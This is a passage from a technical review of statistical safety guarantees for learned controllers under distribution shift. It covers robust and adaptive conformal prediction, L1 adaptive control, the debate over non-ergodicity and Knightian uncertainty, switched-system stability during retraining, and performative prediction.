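A large radius makes the bound wide, so some researchers try to explain part of the shift and use the radius only for the rest. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider a vehicle among moving obstacles whose behaviour depends on an observable quantity, such as traffic density. They train a generative model, a program that produces synthetic data, to imitate the prediction errors at different values of that quantity. In operation, the vehicle measures the current value, generates matching synthetic errors, and calculates a conformal bound from them. It then plans a path that avoids every position within the bound.

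The radius r has to cover only the gap between the synthetic errors and the real ones. Rahaman and colleagues measure this gap with a strict version of Wasserstein distance, which uses the largest distance that any probability mass has to move, not the average. If no error grows by more than r, adding r to the bound is enough. The guarantee limits the probability of a collision during the whole run, provided the radius covers the gap and the planner can find a permitted path at every step. Wider bounds make such a path harder to find.

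Their test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten environments that differed more and more from the original. They trained the generative model on five of these and kept the other five unseen. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. With a target of 90%, they compared four versions of the planner:

- With errors from the original environment only, the vehicle collided frequently when it had to follow its first plan to the end.
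- With synthetic errors but no allowance for the remaining gap, collisions still occurred.
- With an allowance estimated from test data, the vehicle reached the target coverage in all ten environments and almost never collided.
- With an allowance calculated from a mathematical bound on the generative model's error, the results were about as good.

When the vehicle could replan at each step, collisions became rarer even in the versions whose bounds failed, so an absence of collisions is weak evidence that a bound is valid. The near-perfect safety under a 90% target also suggests that the vehicle drove more cautiously than the target required. This caution also takes computing time. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors as well brought the total to less than half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough because it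 is within their one-second limit, but the simulated vehicle's time step is an eighth of a second.

The other way to get a small radius is to make the controller enforce it. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) starts with a known model whose trajectories converge, and a real system that differs from it by unknown forces and unknown noise. A predictor compares the expected state with the measured one, and an adaptation rule estimates the unknown forces that would explain the difference. A filter removes the rapid fluctuations from this estimate, and the controller cancels what remains. The method guarantees that the distribution of the real state stays within a Wasserstein radius of the model's distribution at every moment up to a chosen time. Engineers can calculate the radius before operation, without any samples from the real system. They can then plan with the model and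 add the radius as a margin.

This approach derives the radius from other assumptions. Engineers must know limits on how quickly the unknown forces and noise can grow with the state, and on how abruptly they can vary. Forces in directions that the motors cannot counter, such as a side wind on a vehicle that can only push forwards, must be weaker than the model's own tendency to converge. These assumptions resemble the error bound r in robust control, but they allow noise of unlimited size, and the conclusion is about distributions.

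The radius cannot shrink to zero even if the model is perfect, because the analysis compares the real system with a model that has its own independent noise. If the trajectories of two identical systems converge at a rate λ and their separate noise has strength σ, the average squared gap between them settles at σ²/λ, even though the distance between their distributions is zero. A smaller radius also requires a faster filter and more frequent measurements. Engineers have flown earlier forms of this adaptive control on a NASA subscale aircraft and a Learjet, but Gahlawat and colleagues support the claim about distributions with mathematical analysis, not flight data.

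### Who supplies the radius

Most of this work still requires someone to choose the radius, and critics can fairly ask why that choice is better than a guess. Hashemi and colleagues concede that engineers usually do not know the radius in advance. Rahaman and colleagues write that the radius is impossible to know without prior knowledge, and that engineers could treat it as a setting to adjust by trial. In the experiments by Hashemi and colleagues and by Herceg and Antunes, the researchers created the shift and kept it inside the radius. Those tests confirm that the calculations work and that ignoring a shift is dangerous, but they give no evidence that a real shift would stay inside the radius.

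Real shifts can be large. When COVID-19 reached the 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose 11.1 percentage points in about six weeks, from 9.4% to 20.5%. Total variation is at least as large as the change in any event's probability, so the distance between the two patient populations was at least 0.11. A hospital that had certified a 1% failure rate with a radius of 0.05 would have promised a failure rate of at most 6%, but at a distance of at least 0.11, the α + ρ bound is at least 12%.

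Defenders of the approach reply that every guarantee based on past data assumes a radius. Ordinary statistical guarantees assume a radius of zero, usually without stating it, and that assumption is almost certainly false. Stating a number lets other people check it. The hospital could have discovered that 0.05 was wrong by counting alerts. However, while a single event that moves too far is enough to refute a radius, confirming one takes far more data. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 simulated trajectories from each system to estimate theirs, and anyone with that many real trajectories could calibrate on them directly.

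Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to find how large a shift the system can tolerate. If a regulator accepts a 5% failure rate and the system has a 1% bound, the failure rate stays acceptable under any shift of up to 0.04 in total variation. For the camera, a rise in fog from 2% to 6% of images is a shift of that size, and engineers can check weather records to see whether it is plausible. This makes the reply convincing when the shift is a change in the mix of known conditions. It is less convincing for worn brakes or for drivers who behave in new ways, because nobody has records that translate those changes into a distance between distributions. For such changes, limits on physical quantities, such as the braking force that remains after a year's wear, are easier to defend.

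Gradual drift can also take the environment outside the radius. In the worst case, successive shifts in total variation distance add up, so an environment that drifts by 0.02 a month could pass a radius of 0.05 in the third month, even though no single month brought a noticeable change. The engineers would have to collect new calibration data before then, or start with a larger radius and accept its drawbacks from the first day.

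## The case that past data cannot supply the needed probabilities

Engineers usually take a shift radius, a failure rate or a noise distribution from past records. Sceptics argue that the records do not contain these numbers when people shape the environment. They say more data or a larger radius would not help, because the future of such an environment has no fixed relation to its past.

### Risk and uncertainty

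In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Fog on a coast is a risk, because weather records show how often it occurs. But drivers might learn to cut in front of driverless cars because those cars always brake, and nobody has a record of how often a population changes its habits in this way.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) cites Knight's distinction and a long line of scholars who argue that a single probability distribution cannot adequately represent ignorance. One alternative is to use a set of distributions without saying how likely each one is. A shift radius defines such a set, but engineers must still know that the new distribution lies in it, and a sceptic would deny that they can know this.

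*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) says that economists think of an open environment as one in which new events have no statistical relation to earlier ones. It suggests that the slow progress of robotics and self-driving cars is a sign that the real world is open in this sense. That evidence has since weakened. Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on one day in 2025, although California later ordered the company off the state's freeways.

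### The argument from non-ergodic environments

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have developed the most detailed version of the argument. *Making AI Meaningful Again* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that every statistical model needs a stable environment. A spam filter works because people label spam consistently, but political and economic events have no consistent relation to the oil price. Even a good model quickly becomes invalid, they write, if the relation between input and output changes slightly, and it fails without warning.

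Their later work bases the argument on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over all possible runs. More exactly, a system whose probability law does not change over time is ergodic if it cannot be divided into two regions, each with positive probability, with no run ever crossing from one to the other.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, while a typical player loses about 5% a round. The loop that halves or triples its state can behave the same way.

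Their argument about machine learning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Performance on past data predicts performance in operation only if both sets of data come from the same distribution.
2. People and the environments they live in are complex systems, and complex systems are non-ergodic.
3. If a process is non-ergodic, the distribution met in operation differs from the one that produced the training data.
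4. Therefore a low error on past data guarantees nothing about future errors, however large the sample.

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) goes much further and concludes that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) replies that the book shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. A practical impossibility would still be a problem for guarantees, because engineers cannot use a probability in a certificate if they cannot obtain it in practice.

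The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "non-ergodic" to "a different distribution". Li (2025), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, points out that a process can be non-ergodic even if its distribution never changes. For example, someone might draw one coin at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, then toss it forever. Before anyone knows which kind of coin it is, every toss has a 50% chance of heads, yet the long-run share of heads will be either 90% or 10%. The process is therefore non-ergodic, but a hundred tosses almost certainly reveal which kind of coin it is, so they predict its future frequency of heads very well. The tosses are also exchangeable, so conformal prediction still applies.

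The controller built on one estimate is non-ergodic for the same reason. An observer who watched one such loop forever would learn whether that loop is stable, but not that 1.2% of data sets produce an unstable loop.

Ergodicity doesn't make a sample representative either. A market that switches between calm and crisis about once a decade can be ergodic, but a year of data will probably show only one of the two conditions. Some researchers also use "ergodic" more loosely. *Algorithmic Information Forecastability* (2023) calls a series "forecast ergodic" if enough past data would allow someone to estimate its future. If "non-ergodic" means the opposite of that, the second premise assumes the argument's conclusion.

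The sceptics would do better to replace "non-ergodic" with "non-stationary", which means that the probability law changes over time. *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental effects of AI, lists such changes among the difficulties of real environments and notes that a model's own deployment often causes them. The argument is then valid, but its second premise becomes an empirical claim about how much and how quickly the law changes in a particular task.

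### Whether a machine can learn a true probability

Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, addresses the sceptics' question with a theorem. A true probability is the objective chance of an event given everything that has happened so far. A machine learns it only if all but finitely many of its estimates are correct and it is certain that they are. The theorem states that a machine with unlimited time, memory and data can learn a true probability if and only if it can observe the probability directly, by calculating a frequency over the complete population of cases. For events that arrive over time, this requires an endless record.

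The proof assumes that the relevant kind of event recurs forever, with a chance that doesn't approach zero. Successive cases need not be independent, but the true probability must be the same in all but finitely many of them. A machine therefore needs some assumption of identical distribution.

Kim treats forecasting as a game that Nature wins whenever the true probability differs from the forecast. In an example from 1985, the two always differ. If the forecast is 50% or less, the true probability is 50 percentage points higher, so a 30% forecast of rain means an 80% chance of rain. If the forecast is above 50%, the true probability is 100% minus the forecast, so an 80% forecast means a 20% chance. A machine that must forecast before observing Nature's choice cannot rule out such a world. The machine fails if it is wrong infinitely often, even if it is also right infinitely often.

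Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, add that no finite record can prove that its data are independent and identically distributed. They argue that it is circular for a machine to rely on this assumption to learn a true probability. They also reject the reply that engineers need only an approximation, arguing that if an ideal machine cannot learn the exact value, no real machine can prove that its estimate is close enough to it. They do give one example of a probability that a machine can learn, that of a sentence in a finite, idealised body of text.

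These results set a much higher standard than a statistical guarantee has to meet. Kim and Kang want certainty from the record alone, whereas an engineer wants an upper bound that holds with stated confidence under a stated assumption. That assumption can have support outside the record. For example, an inspector who tests 300 motors drawn at random from a delivery of 10,000 knows that the tested and untested motors are exchangeable, because the inspector made the draw.

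The charge of circularity also depends on what the machine is meant to learn. Nobody can tell from a rainy day whether the true chance of rain was 30% or 80%, so nobody can count how often a forecast equalled the true probability. Collisions are visible, so Majumdar and colleagues could count them without knowing any true probability. But the sceptics are right on the narrower point that the count gave no reason to think future environments would resemble the sampled ones.

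### What the argument rules out

The argument rules out any unconditional promise. A promise that "this vehicle will fail on at most 1% of trips", with no limit on place, conditions or time, covers futures that no sample represents. A promise restricted to an operational domain is different, and even the sceptics accept something close to it. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to manage highway driving in near-average weather and maintenance work in nuclear plants, because such tasks are narrow and repetitive.

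Engineers who certify aircraft and similar systems have a comparable answer. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that nobody can foresee most unknown events, so engineers should extend what they know and reduce the "unknown unknowns" as far as possible. This is a sensible policy but not a guarantee, because nobody can count the unknown events that remain.

Some guarantees do not need a learned probability. Code that clips a learned correction keeps a suitable control loop stable whatever the learned component does, as long as the physical limits hold. Other procedures adjust their error bounds during operation without assuming a distribution. The argument from non-ergodic environments does not apply to either kind of guarantee.

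The sceptics' case also depends on how irregular the environment of a given task is. Their examples come mainly from language, markets and the human brain. Landgrebe and Smith extend the claim to all organisms and all of inanimate nature, and illustrate it with a bottle of water, whose particles behave non-ergodically when someone heats or shakes it. But a thermostat can hold heated water at 60 degrees without predicting any particle's path. An engineer needs regularity only in the quantities that the controller measures and changes.

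A good controller can even make a balancing robot's tilt ergodic. Suppose the tilt follows x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t), where w(t) is a disturbance drawn independently from a fixed distribution at each step. Two runs that start one unit apart and receive the same disturbances are half a unit apart after one step and less than 0.001 apart after ten. The effect of the starting point fades, so every long run has the same average. If the factor without control is 1.5, the gap grows 58-fold in ten steps. The disturbances may change, but an engineer can often limit their size by physical means, which is much easier than predicting a conversation.

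Feedback also reduces how far ahead the system must predict. Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko showed in 2026 that no algorithm can reliably learn some dynamical systems even from infinite data, according to the University of Cambridge. They found that short-term prediction was accurate in chaotic systems, but small errors compounded and ruined long-term prediction. A balancing robot measures its tilt again at every step, so it mostly needs short-term prediction. The researchers also produced an algorithm with error bounds and tested it on more than 40 years of Arctic sea-ice data. Their result is more useful to an engineer than a claim about all complex systems, because it distinguishes which problems an algorithm can solve.

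Tasks that involve irreversible harm are harder. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) gives driving as an example of a non-ergodic process, because one inattentive second can have permanent consequences. A driver's record of safe trips contains no fatal crash, so its average leaves out the event that matters most. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over many separate runs, including those that end in a collision. Their bound therefore doesn't require ergodicity over time, where the average over one run equals the average over all runs.

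Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, questions whether people do any better than machines. Nobody predicts hurricanes or market crashes precisely, and the best tools for coping with a hurricane are imperfect computer models. If approximations are enough for people to cope, they may be enough for a machine too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation. That may be a reason to keep a person in charge, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will respond adequately.

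### Recognising the edge of the domain

Sceptics have a good reply to guarantees that cover only certain conditions. A guarantee for clear weather and ordinary roads helps only if the system detects when it leaves those conditions, and in many systems a learned component has to do this. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, and *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) both warn that a learned component's confidence is a poor guide when inputs are unfamiliar. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the component detects that conditions have changed, and engineers have estimated this accuracy from past data too.

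The strength of this rejoinder depends on how the system detects the boundary. A balancing robot can use a gyroscope to detect that its tilt has passed 15 degrees, and a car can use a satellite receiver to detect that it has left a mapped area. These instruments can fail, but their errors do not depend on whether a scene resembles old photographs. The rejoinder is much weaker for a boundary such as "no construction zones", because a camera system has to recognise cones, temporary signs and workers in arrangements that may be new.

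Measured boundaries also miss conditions that nobody thought to list. The San Francisco blackout happened inside Waymo's service area, so a check of each car's position would have found nothing wrong. The reply is therefore partly convincing for every system in an open environment, but much less so for a robot in a closed hall, where an engineer can list and measure most of what might change.

Designers can rely less on learned recognition by choosing cruder boundaries. A car needs only its location to follow California's order to stay off freeways. An order to avoid freeway construction zones would have left far more roads open, but the car would have had to recognise every zone in time.

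## The case for adapting during operation

Some researchers agree with sceptics that past data don't reveal the future distribution, and design systems that don't require this information. Such a system compares each prediction with its outcome, widens its error bound when outcomes fall outside it too often, and narrows the bound when they do so too rarely. This adjustment uses data from after the shift, whereas robust conformal prediction uses none and so has to fix one cautious bound in advance.

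### Correcting the bound after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turn one fixed number in conformal prediction into a variable. The delivery robot's engineers chose a miss rate of 10% and therefore always used the 90th smallest of their 99 calibration errors. In the adaptive version, 10% remains the target α, but a working miss rate α_t, which also starts at 0.1, determines which error to use:

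1. Take the k-th smallest error as the bound for the next stop, where k is 100·(1 − α_t) rounded up.
2. Watch where the robot stops. Set err_t to 1 if the error exceeds the bound (a miss) and to 0 if it doesn't.
3. Update the working rate: α_{t+1} = α_t + γ·(α − err_t).

Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005 in their experiments. With that value, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, from 0.1 to 0.0955, and the robot then uses the 91st smallest error. A stop within the bound raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine of them offset one miss. The working rate therefore holds steady only if a tenth of stops are misses.

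Suppose worn brakes raise the share of misses from 10% to 30%. The working rate then falls by about 0.001 per stop at first, and the bound widens until the misses are back to 10%. If the misses reach 10% when the bound is at the 98th smallest error, and their share falls evenly along the way, the first half of the correction takes about 55 stops. Nobody has to notice that the brakes are the cause or measure the distance between the old and new distributions.

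The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T steps,

average miss rate = α + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γ·T).

The working rate cannot wander far. If it falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite, so the next stop cannot be a miss and the rate rises. If it exceeds one, the bound excludes every outcome, so the next stop must be a miss and the rate falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

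|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γ·T).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. With a target and starting rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the average miss rate is within about 0.18 of the target after 1,000 steps and within about 0.018 after 10,000. Most of that margin is below the target, where too few misses make the robot overcautious but not dangerous. The working rate starts only 0.105 above its lowest possible value, so the average miss rate after 1,000 steps can be at most 0.121.

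Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four on which a fixed bound clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive bound's coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows. Its coverage also stayed close to 90% on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, ordered by time zone, while the fixed bound's coverage dropped whenever the time zone changed. But the adaptive bound's coverage on the stocks varied widely when they scored raw errors instead of errors relative to the predicted volatility, so a poor choice of score can make the method unreliable in practice.

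The method also needs each outcome soon after the prediction. The robot can measure its stopping point within seconds, but a hospital may not learn for days whether a patient had sepsis. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes to future work.

### What an average over time leaves out

The long-run bound limits how many misses occur but not when. Suppose the robot never misses on dry floors and always misses on wet ones, because every wet stop is longer than anything in the calibration data. It makes 180 dry stops, then 20 wet ones, and repeats this cycle. During the wet stops the working rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which still gives a finite bound on each stop, and the next 180 dry stops bring it back to 0.1. The average miss rate is exactly 10%, which satisfies the long-run bound, even though the robot misses at every wet stop.

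A larger step size shortens such clusters of misses. With γ = 0.05, the robot can miss at most three times in a row from a working rate of 0.1 before its bound becomes infinite. But a single miss moves the bound from the 90th smallest error to the 95th, so the bound fluctuates even when nothing has changed. An infinite bound is also useless to a planner. If the error at every stop exceeded all 99 calibration errors, the method would still meet its target miss rate, because it would eventually give an infinite bound nine times out of ten and miss on the tenth.

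Later accuracy cannot undo early harm either. If the robot injures someone at stop 50, the next 9,950 stops can still bring the average back to 10%.

Gibbs and Candès bound the typical gap between the true miss rate at a single step and the target, but only for a particular model of how the environment changes. Even if the environment doesn't change and the calibration errors are ideal, the bound is about 5 percentage points at γ = 0.005.

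Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write that adaptive conformal prediction "generally fails to provide probabilistic control guarantees". A controller's safety proof typically needs the model error to stay within its bound throughout a run, with a probability that engineers can state beforehand, and an average over time doesn't supply that probability. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), however, claims a probabilistic guarantee that the state stays in a safe set, using an adaptive conformal bound as the safety margin. Any such claim must rest on further assumptions, since the long-run bound alone permits the 20 misses in a row on the wet floor.

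### Adjusting decisions directly

A wide error bound can make a robot cautious about things that don't matter, such as a pedestrian on the far side of a square who turned unexpectedly. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust the decision itself. A single number λ sets how aggressively the system acts, and after each step the system updates it by

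λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η·(ε − loss_t),

where ε is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size. Take a factory robot that picks items from a conveyor belt, with λ as the belt's speed (from 0 to 1) and the share of failed grasps as the loss. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a step in which 20% of grasps fail lowers the speed by 0.015.

The average loss after t steps is at most ε plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, again for any sequence of data. This guarantee assumes that some setting of λ is cautious enough that keeping to it, or to anything more cautious, for a fixed number of steps brings the average loss down to the target, whatever happens. Lekeufack and colleagues call this assumption "eventually safe". A prediction bound can always meet it by becoming infinite, but a vehicle may have no action that is always safe. Engineers have to use their knowledge of the process to establish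 that a safe action exists, so the guarantee still depends partly on a worst-case argument.

In the conveyor simulation, each grasp failed with probability 0.2·λ, where λ is the speed as a fraction of the maximum, so the right speed for a 5% failure limit was a quarter of the maximum. The controller wasn't given this formula, but it kept average failures within the limit over 1,000 simulated runs and picked about as many items as a controller given the right speed.

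Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians whose paths came from a real video. λ set how strongly the robot avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | yes |
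| Conformal prediction bounds, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 4.6–5.2 m | 0.08–0.80 m | yes, in all three |
| Direct adjustment, slowest step size | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | yes |
| Direct adjustment, three faster step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | 3.6–4.0 m | 1.1–1.3 m | no |
| Always very cautious | never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.3 m | no |

Direct adjustment was faster than prediction bounds at every step size and avoided collisions when it adapted quickly enough. But every planner in the table met the 2-metre target on average, including the one that ignored people and hit someone, so the target is a poor measure of safety in this task. It suits the conveyor task better, because a failed grasp does about the same harm whenever it happens and the robot can try again. The crossing is also a single scene, in which the recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot.

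### Adaptive bounds inside a controller

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses an adaptive bound to fly a simulated quadcopter through wind. A neural network estimates the wind's force and keeps learning during the flight. The controller plans half a second ahead, looking for a path surrounded by a tube that lies entirely clear of obstacles. The tube's width depends on the current bound on the network's error.

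The drone cannot measure the error in force directly, so it compares how far its state moved over the last half second with how far the model predicted it would. Cherenson and Panagou assume a limit L on how quickly the error can change, so even a brief large error must have a visible effect. If the accumulated effect is at most q, and q is small enough, the error never exceeded √(2·L·q). With L = 2 and q = 0.04, that bound is 0.4. The drone can check each forecast only after half a second, so the method keeps ten separate thresholds and updates them in turn.

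In a five-second flight past three obstacles, the adaptive bound covered the true error 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the drone passed through a narrow gap. A version that took its bound from a disturbance observer, an older technique for estimating unknown forces, covered the error only 50% of the time and hit an obstacle. When Cherenson and Panagou stopped the network from learning but kept the adaptive bound, the bound still met the target, with 94.0% coverage, but it was too wide for the drone to fit through the gap.

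The long-run guarantee is weak over such a short flight, because each of the ten thresholds changes only about ten times. It also assumes that the controller can always find a safe action under the current bound. This is a strong assumption, because a sudden gust could widen the bound while the drone is already inside the gap.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses an adaptive bound to decide when a fallback controller should take over. A learned function scores the safety of each action the main controller proposes. The filter subtracts an allowance for the function's recent errors from this score, and if the result is too low, the fallback acts instead. Unlike the fallback in a Simplex architecture, this one is also learned and is unverified. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their guarantee "soft". It limits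 the long-run share of steps at which the allowance was too small.

They tested it on a simulated car that uses camera images to steer to a series of goals among obstacles. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the figures are averages over 25 runs.

| Controller | Steps scored as unsafe | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
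| Adaptive filter, 50% target miss rate | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive filter, 10% target miss rate | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter cut unsafe steps to a seventh of the fixed filter's total and used the fallback only slightly more. Both filters kept the car from reaching most of its goals. An unsafe step is one at which the learned function gave a low score, not a collision, so the count misses states that the function wrongly scores as safe.

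*Neural Barriers* (2026) reports physical experiments in wind turbulence. In these tests, an earlier adaptive controller broke its safety limits when the dynamics changed drastically, while controllers with a neural model of the changing dynamics came much closer to staying within them.

### Retraining as switching

Operators also adapt a system by retraining its controller from time to time and installing the new version. Switching between versions can make the loop unstable even if each version passes a stability test on its own. For example, a process might have two deviations, x and y. Controller A makes the next x equal to 2y and the next y equal to 0. Controller B makes the next y equal to 2x and the next x equal to 0. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. But if the operator alternates between them, starting with A from x = 0 and y = 1, the state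 goes to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), doubling at every step.

Control engineers call a loop that changes between controllers a switched system. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a system that switches among stable linear systems is stable if the switching is slow enough on average. The proof uses a separate Lyapunov function for each controller, which decays while that controller is active. At a switch, the proof changes to the new controller's function, whose value at the same state may be higher.

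Suppose an update can multiply the value by at most 4, and the value otherwise decays at a rate of 0.1 per hour. After t hours and N updates,

V(t) ≤ 4^N · e^(−0.1·t) · V(0).

The average dwell time τ limits the number of updates in any period of t hours to N₀ + t/τ, where N₀ allows for an occasional burst. The right-hand side then shrinks in the long run if τ exceeds ln 4/0.1, or about 13.9 hours. With one update a day, the bound falls by 64% from each update to the next, but with one every 12 hours, it grows by 20%. This argument then no longer proves that the loop is stable, though it might still be, because the factor of 4 is a worst case.

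A burst of updates is safe only if the loop can tolerate the temporary rise in V. Four updates in one afternoon could multiply V by as much as 256. If V is the squared distance from the target, the distance could grow sixteenfold, which could take a nonlinear process outside the region where its proof holds. Engineers also need to know whether the gap they tested is the minimum time between updates or only the average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a gap is long enough if it separates every pair of switches but not if it is only the average.

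The theorem by Hespanha and Morse assumes that every controller is stable, but retraining can produce an unstable one. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) describes extensions that allow unstable periods if the stable ones are long enough. Suppose a bad update makes V grow at 0.2 per hour for three hours before the operator restores the old controller. The two switches and the growth can multiply V by about 29, and the old controller then needs about 34 hours to bring V back down to its original level. If the operator takes ten hours to notice, the recovery takes about 48 hours.

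Designers can reduce the required gap by restricting the updates. If every new controller must make the same Lyapunov function decay, an update no longer raises V, the factor of 4 becomes 1, and the minimum gap is zero. However, this rules out good controllers that need a different function. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) restricts updates statistically instead. It limits the ratio of the new controller's probability of taking any action to that of a trusted old controller, and uses data from the old controller to set the limit. As with any limit on this density ratio, the rate of safety violations can then rise by at most the same factor. The method assumes that the environment stays the same, so it controls the risk of updating but does not help with the change that made the update necessary.

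When the environment changes rapidly, the estimates need frequent updates, but the dwell-time argument holds only if enough time passes between controller switches. Waiting is right only while the installed controller still stabilises the loop. When the process constant rose from 1.5 to 2.7, the old controller let the deviation grow at every step, so waiting 14 hours to replace it would have been far worse than switching early. A verified fallback controller can keep the process stable while engineers check the replacement, provided its safety margin is wide enough to cover the change.

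## Whether a guarantee survives the system's own effect on its data

Retraining a controller changes the data that the system produces. Engineers measure an error bound on trajectories from one controller and use it to design another. The new controller applies different forces and takes the process into states where nobody has measured the error. New measurements would give a new bound, which would require yet another controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a circular dependence. This policy-induced shift in the data occurs even if nothing outside the system changes.

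According to Prinster and colleagues, earlier conformal methods can give valid bounds for the actions of any fixed controller, but the guarantee no longer holds once engineers use those bounds to choose the controller.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Researchers first studied this problem in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the program's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of a run's length.

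Suppose a driving program makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps when engineers test it on situations from an expert's trips. On a 100-step trip, that suggests an average of 0.1 mistakes. But the expert never left the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back onto it. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also a mistake, and the average rises to about 4.9. On a trip twice as long, it is about 18.8, nearly four times as many. A test on the expert's data would give 0.1% for either trip length, whether or not the program could recover from a mistake.

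A stable loop limits this growth because the effect of each mistake fades, but the engineers cannot assume stability when it is what they are trying to prove. One of Ross and Bagnell's remedies was to replace the expert gradually, retraining the program at each step on the situations that the current mixture of expert and program met. Later methods also combine small changes with new data.

### A safety margin that causes the failure

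Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which a correct error bound makes a safe system unsafe. The example uses a barrier function h, which is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The controller must keep h from falling too fast as h nears zero. The designer adds a margin r for the model's error, as with the robust Lyapunov condition.

The model is dx/dt = u, but the real process follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)·u. Safety means x ≥ 0, so h = x, and runs start evenly spread between 0 and 1. The example then has three steps:

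1. Engineers calibrate with u = −1 for one unit of time. In reality x rises, so every run is safe. The model's error has size (2 + x)·|u| and is greatest at the end of a run, where it lies between 3.7 and 6.4, depending on the start. In 90% of runs it stays below about 6.2.
2. They set r = 6.2 and let the new controller choose the action closest to −1 that satisfies u + γ·x ≥ r. The decay rate γ sets how quickly h may fall. With γ = 1, the action is u = 6.2 − x, which is at least 5.2 for every start.
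3. According to the model, this pushes x up, away from the boundary. In reality x falls at a speed of at least 6.2 and drops below zero within about 0.12 time units, wherever it started.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove a looser limit on the exit time, about 0.19 for these values. The error exceeds 12, twice the bound, at the first instant of every new run, although the bound held for the runs that produced it. The margin alone causes the failure, because without it the controller would have used u = −x for these starts and x would never have fallen.

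The example is artificial, because the model has the direction of the control's effect wrong and applying a positive u even once would have revealed the error. But the calibration data contained no positive u. Data from a working system can have the same gap, since a conservative controller may never apply the actions that a new design would use.

Repeated calibration doesn't help here. The new runs give a 90% bound of about 15.3, and runs of a controller that uses this bound as its margin give a bound of about 41.7. The margin keeps growing, and every run remains unsafe.

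### Stable points

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave a general account of what they called performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict. Suppose routing software predicts a street's travel time, and a longer prediction sends drivers elsewhere, so that a prediction of θ minutes leads to an actual average of 30 − 0.5·θ. A prediction of 10 leads to an actual time of 25. Retraining on that result gives a prediction of 25, which leads to an actual time of 17.5. The next retraining leads to 21.25, and with further retraining the sequence settles at 20.

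Twenty minutes is a stable point, meaning that this prediction best fits the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to such a point if the data respond weakly enough to the prediction and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. If drivers reacted more strongly, making the actual time 50 − 1.5·θ, a stable point would still exist at 20, but retraining from 21 would give 18.5, 22.25 and 16.6, each further from 20.

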